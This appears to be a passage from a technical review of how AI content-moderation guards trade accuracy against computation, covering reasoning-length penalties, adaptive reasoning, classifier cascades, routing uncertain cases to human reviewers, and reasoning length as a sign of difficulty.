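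The table compares each guard without and with its limit on length. F1 is the average of the scores for requests and responses.

| Guard | Output tokens | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 213 → 187 | 77.7 → 77.3 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 208 → 180 | 78.3 → 77.2 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-3B | 281 → 177 | 78.8 → 79.5 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 280 → 177 | 79.6 → 79.6 |

The Eco versions use only 12% to 14% fewer tokens and are slightly less accurate. GuardReasoner-Omni's penalty cuts tokens by 37% with no loss of accuracy. This is a fair comparison because the versions with and without the penalty both went through GRPO and are otherwise the same. The savings probably differ because only GuardReasoner-Omni's reward is higher for shorter outputs when both labels are right.

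At least a third of GuardReasoner-Omni's text was evidently unnecessary for its verdicts. This is consistent with Kmainasi and colleagues' meme model, whose reasoning became shorter during GRPO without any penalty for length. But generating 177 tokens would still take about 7.5 seconds at GuardReasoner-VL-3B's measured speed. To get much closer to the time needed to generate only a label, a model has to skip the reasoning on some items.

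Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Think or Not?*, trained vision-language models to choose whether to reason before answering. They first tried telling a model to skip reasoning on easy questions, but it kept writing full chains. Their method, TON, therefore starts with SFT on examples in which a random half of the reasoning chains are replaced with blank lines. The base model writes the original chains after seeing the correct answers. GRPO follows, with rewards for correct answers and the right format, so the model can try answering with and without reasoning and learn which earns more reward.

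They tested TON on counting objects, geometry problems and finding the right button in phone apps. The first two tasks gave these results:

| Task and model size | Accuracy (%), GRPO → TON | Output tokens, GRPO → TON |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, 3B | 93.5 → 98.5 | 227 → 28 |
| Geometry, 3B | 37 → 51 | 272 → 96 |
| Geometry, 7B | 44 → 61 | 1,069 → 112 |

The savings are far larger than those from length penalties. The accuracy gains are harder to interpret because, on these two tasks, TON had an extra SFT stage that the GRPO models apparently did not. That stage may account for much of the improvement, especially in geometry.

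On phone navigation, a fine-tuned 3B model got 52.1% of the items right both with and without reasoning, and another 14.5% right only without it. This doesn't mean that reasoning lowered overall accuracy, since the model may have got other items right only with reasoning.

None of these tasks is moderation, so it is unclear whether a guard trained this way would learn to answer immediately on obvious posts and reason about subtle ones, or just stop reasoning. The model averaged 28 tokens on the counting task, so it seems to have skipped reasoning nearly every time. A moderation test would need to measure how often the guard reasons on easy and on difficult items, as well as the average token count.

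### Passing on the uncertain cases

In a cascade, a fast classifier handles every item and passes some of them to a slower model or a person. If the fast stage takes $t_{\text{fast}}$ per item, the slow one takes $t_{\text{slow}}$, and a share $q$ of the items goes on to the slow stage, the average time is

$$t = t_{\text{fast}} + q\,t_{\text{slow}}.$$

With ResponseGuard as the fast stage and GuardReasoner-VL-3B as the slow one, the measured times give these totals for text:

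| Share passed on | Average time per item | One million items on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 s | 19 hours |
| 2.5% | 0.32 s | 3.7 days |
| 10% | 1.08 s | 12.5 days |
| 50% | 5.13 s | 59 days |

In a cascade, the slow stage uses most of the computation even if it processes only one item in forty. A cascade therefore saves a lot of computation only if the fast stage is reliably confident about most items.

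Low confidence identifies many of ResponseGuard's mistakes. Its error rate is 17.2% overall but only 5.5% on the more confident half of its verdicts, so it is about 29% on the other half. A second stage would have to get more than 71% of those less confident items right to improve on ResponseGuard. If it got all of them right, the system's overall error rate would be about 2.8%. But the same items may also be difficult for a reasoning guard trained on the same data. Na recommends this kind of cascade but did not test one.

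*SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) tested a full cascade on video. The fast stage is a small classifier that takes as input the internal representation of a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B. The system accepts the classifier's top class if its probability is at least 0.9. Otherwise, another model captions the video's frames, and the fine-tuned model reasons over the video, the captions and the classifier's scores. The test set has 535 AI-generated videos in seven classes, including one for safe videos.

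| System | Accuracy averaged over classes (%) | Safe videos passed (%) | Seconds per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier alone | 73.1 | 87.6 | 0.04 |
| Reasoning on every video | 76.7 | 78.4 | 5.02 |
| Cascade | 76.7 | 79.5 | 1.76 |

The cascade was as accurate as reasoning about every video and took about a third of the time. Nahin and colleagues ran it on a B200, a much faster GPU than Na's, but they used a standard research library, so serving software built for speed could change both running times.

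Accuracy averaged over classes doesn't show that the cascade wrongly flagged more of the safe videos, about 20% compared with about 12% for its first-stage classifier alone. On a platform where nearly all videos are safe, the cascade would therefore make more mistakes overall than the classifier.

The gain also doesn't come from reasoning alone. When the researchers withheld the captions and the classifier's scores, the reasoning model's accuracy fell to 69.7%, below the classifier's. The model had been trained with both, which may explain part of the drop. With the scores but not the captions, it reached 75.4%. Much of the second stage's accuracy therefore seems to depend on the first stage's scores.

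On a separate set of real videos, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 cut the average time from 1.7 to 0.41 seconds, while accuracy stayed between 82.0% and 82.9%. Accuracy was highest at 0.6, the setting that used the least reasoning in that range, so there was no sign that more reasoning helped. The accuracy figures are probably a little high because the researchers had also used these videos to select their training data.

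### Cascades on large platforms

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade used at TikTok whose second stage writes no reasoning. A router first compares each new video with a bank of known harmful examples and excludes the 97.5% that look least risky from the second stage. A larger vision-language model then answers "yes" or "no" in a single token, and the probability of that token serves as the score. In live tests on 12 moderation issues, the system acted on 41% more videos, and precision rose by 19%. The company says the system uses 1.5% of the computation needed to run the larger model on every video.

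TikTok's router forwards the videos it rates as risky, while SafeLens forwards those its classifier is unsure about. Routing by risk saves more computation, but a harmful video that the router discards never reaches the larger model. The researchers acknowledge this risk. Their offline tests can't measure it because all the test videos had already passed the router.

A router's rule also has to suit the content. *KidsNanny* (2026) describes an image filter for child safety whose first stage takes 11.7 milliseconds. The filter sends images on to a slower text reasoner if they look unsafe or ambiguous, or if they contain any text. This rule may work well for ordinary photos, but it would send almost every meme to the text reasoner.

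### Passing cases to people

The second stage can also be a human moderator. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to predict when a larger one is wrong. The small model uses the probabilities of the possible labels, the larger model's stated confidence, and whether the larger model flagged the evidence or the policy as inconclusive. The last signal lets a platform send unclear videos to senior reviewers and unclear rules to the people who write the policy.

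The test used 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. For GPT-4o mini, the reported expected cost fell from $42 without human review to $22 with it. That saving appears to count each avoided mistake twice, because the formula leaves caught mistakes out of the total and then subtracts their cost. The test set had 45 mistakes, so each cost about 93 cents. A review costs 64% as much, or about 60 cents, so the 80 reviews alone would have cost about $48, more than the $42 cost without review.

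The published costs imply that the 80 videos the method chose for review still included about 36 of the 45 mistakes. The best simple confidence measure needed 107 reviews to catch about as many. If reviewers are always right, the 80 reviews would be worth their cost if a mistake cost at least 2.2 times as much as a review, which seems likely for serious harms. The method's advantage over simple measures was smaller or absent for several of the other eight models.

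Bachar and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompts but left them out of their results because reasoning inflated confidence and worsened calibration. They give no figures, but this is consistent with the polarized scores of reasoning guards. A cascade can't use a model's confidence to choose which items to pass on if the model is almost always certain, so the first stage should probably answer without reasoning.

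### Reasoning effort as a sign of difficulty

The length of a model's reasoning might identify difficult cases. *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks* (Davidson, 2025) asked 1,854 American adults to compare pairs of invented social media posts, shown as screenshots, and pick the one more likely to break a policy. Three thinking models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, judged the same pairs, almost 30,000 in all.

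People took longer on the pairs that the models reasoned about at greater length. For each model, one standard deviation more reasoning tokens went with just over one extra second of human time, compared with a median time of 11.2 seconds. When both posts used the same slur or neither used one, people took about 4.5 seconds longer and all three models used over one standard deviation more tokens. Of the three models, Davidson could read only Gemini's reasoning, which typically stated that both posts broke the policy and then discussed details such as who was speaking.

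Davidson suggests that unusually long reasoning could flag cases for human review. The study supports the idea that people and models find similar comparisons difficult, but it measured time, not mistakes, and a slow decision can still be correct. Choosing the worse of two posts also differs from judging one post against a rule. For example, two posts with the same slur are hard to rank even if both clearly break the policy.

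Reasoning length may not help identify which verdicts need human review. Na found almost no correlation between length and correctness in GuardReasoner-VL-3B, although the guard's training may have distorted that relationship. Researchers could test this by sending moderators the items with the longest reasoning and an equal number chosen by the model's confidence, then comparing how many verdicts the moderators overturn in each group.

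A drawback of using reasoning length to save computing is that a platform learns the length only after the model has generated the reasoning. Reasoning averaged 303 tokens per pair for o3, 898 for Gemini and 1,600 for Grok, so a million comparisons would use between 0.3 and 1.6 billion tokens. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) proposes a signal that takes even more computing. Several AI agents write justifications for their verdicts on the same item, and the system looks for agents that raise similar considerations but reach opposite conclusions. In the study's sample, this picked cases for human review better than measures based only on the agents' verdicts or on how strongly they disagreed. The signal makes most sense for a system that already collects reasoning from several agents, or for a small set of cases selected by a first stage that uses less computing.
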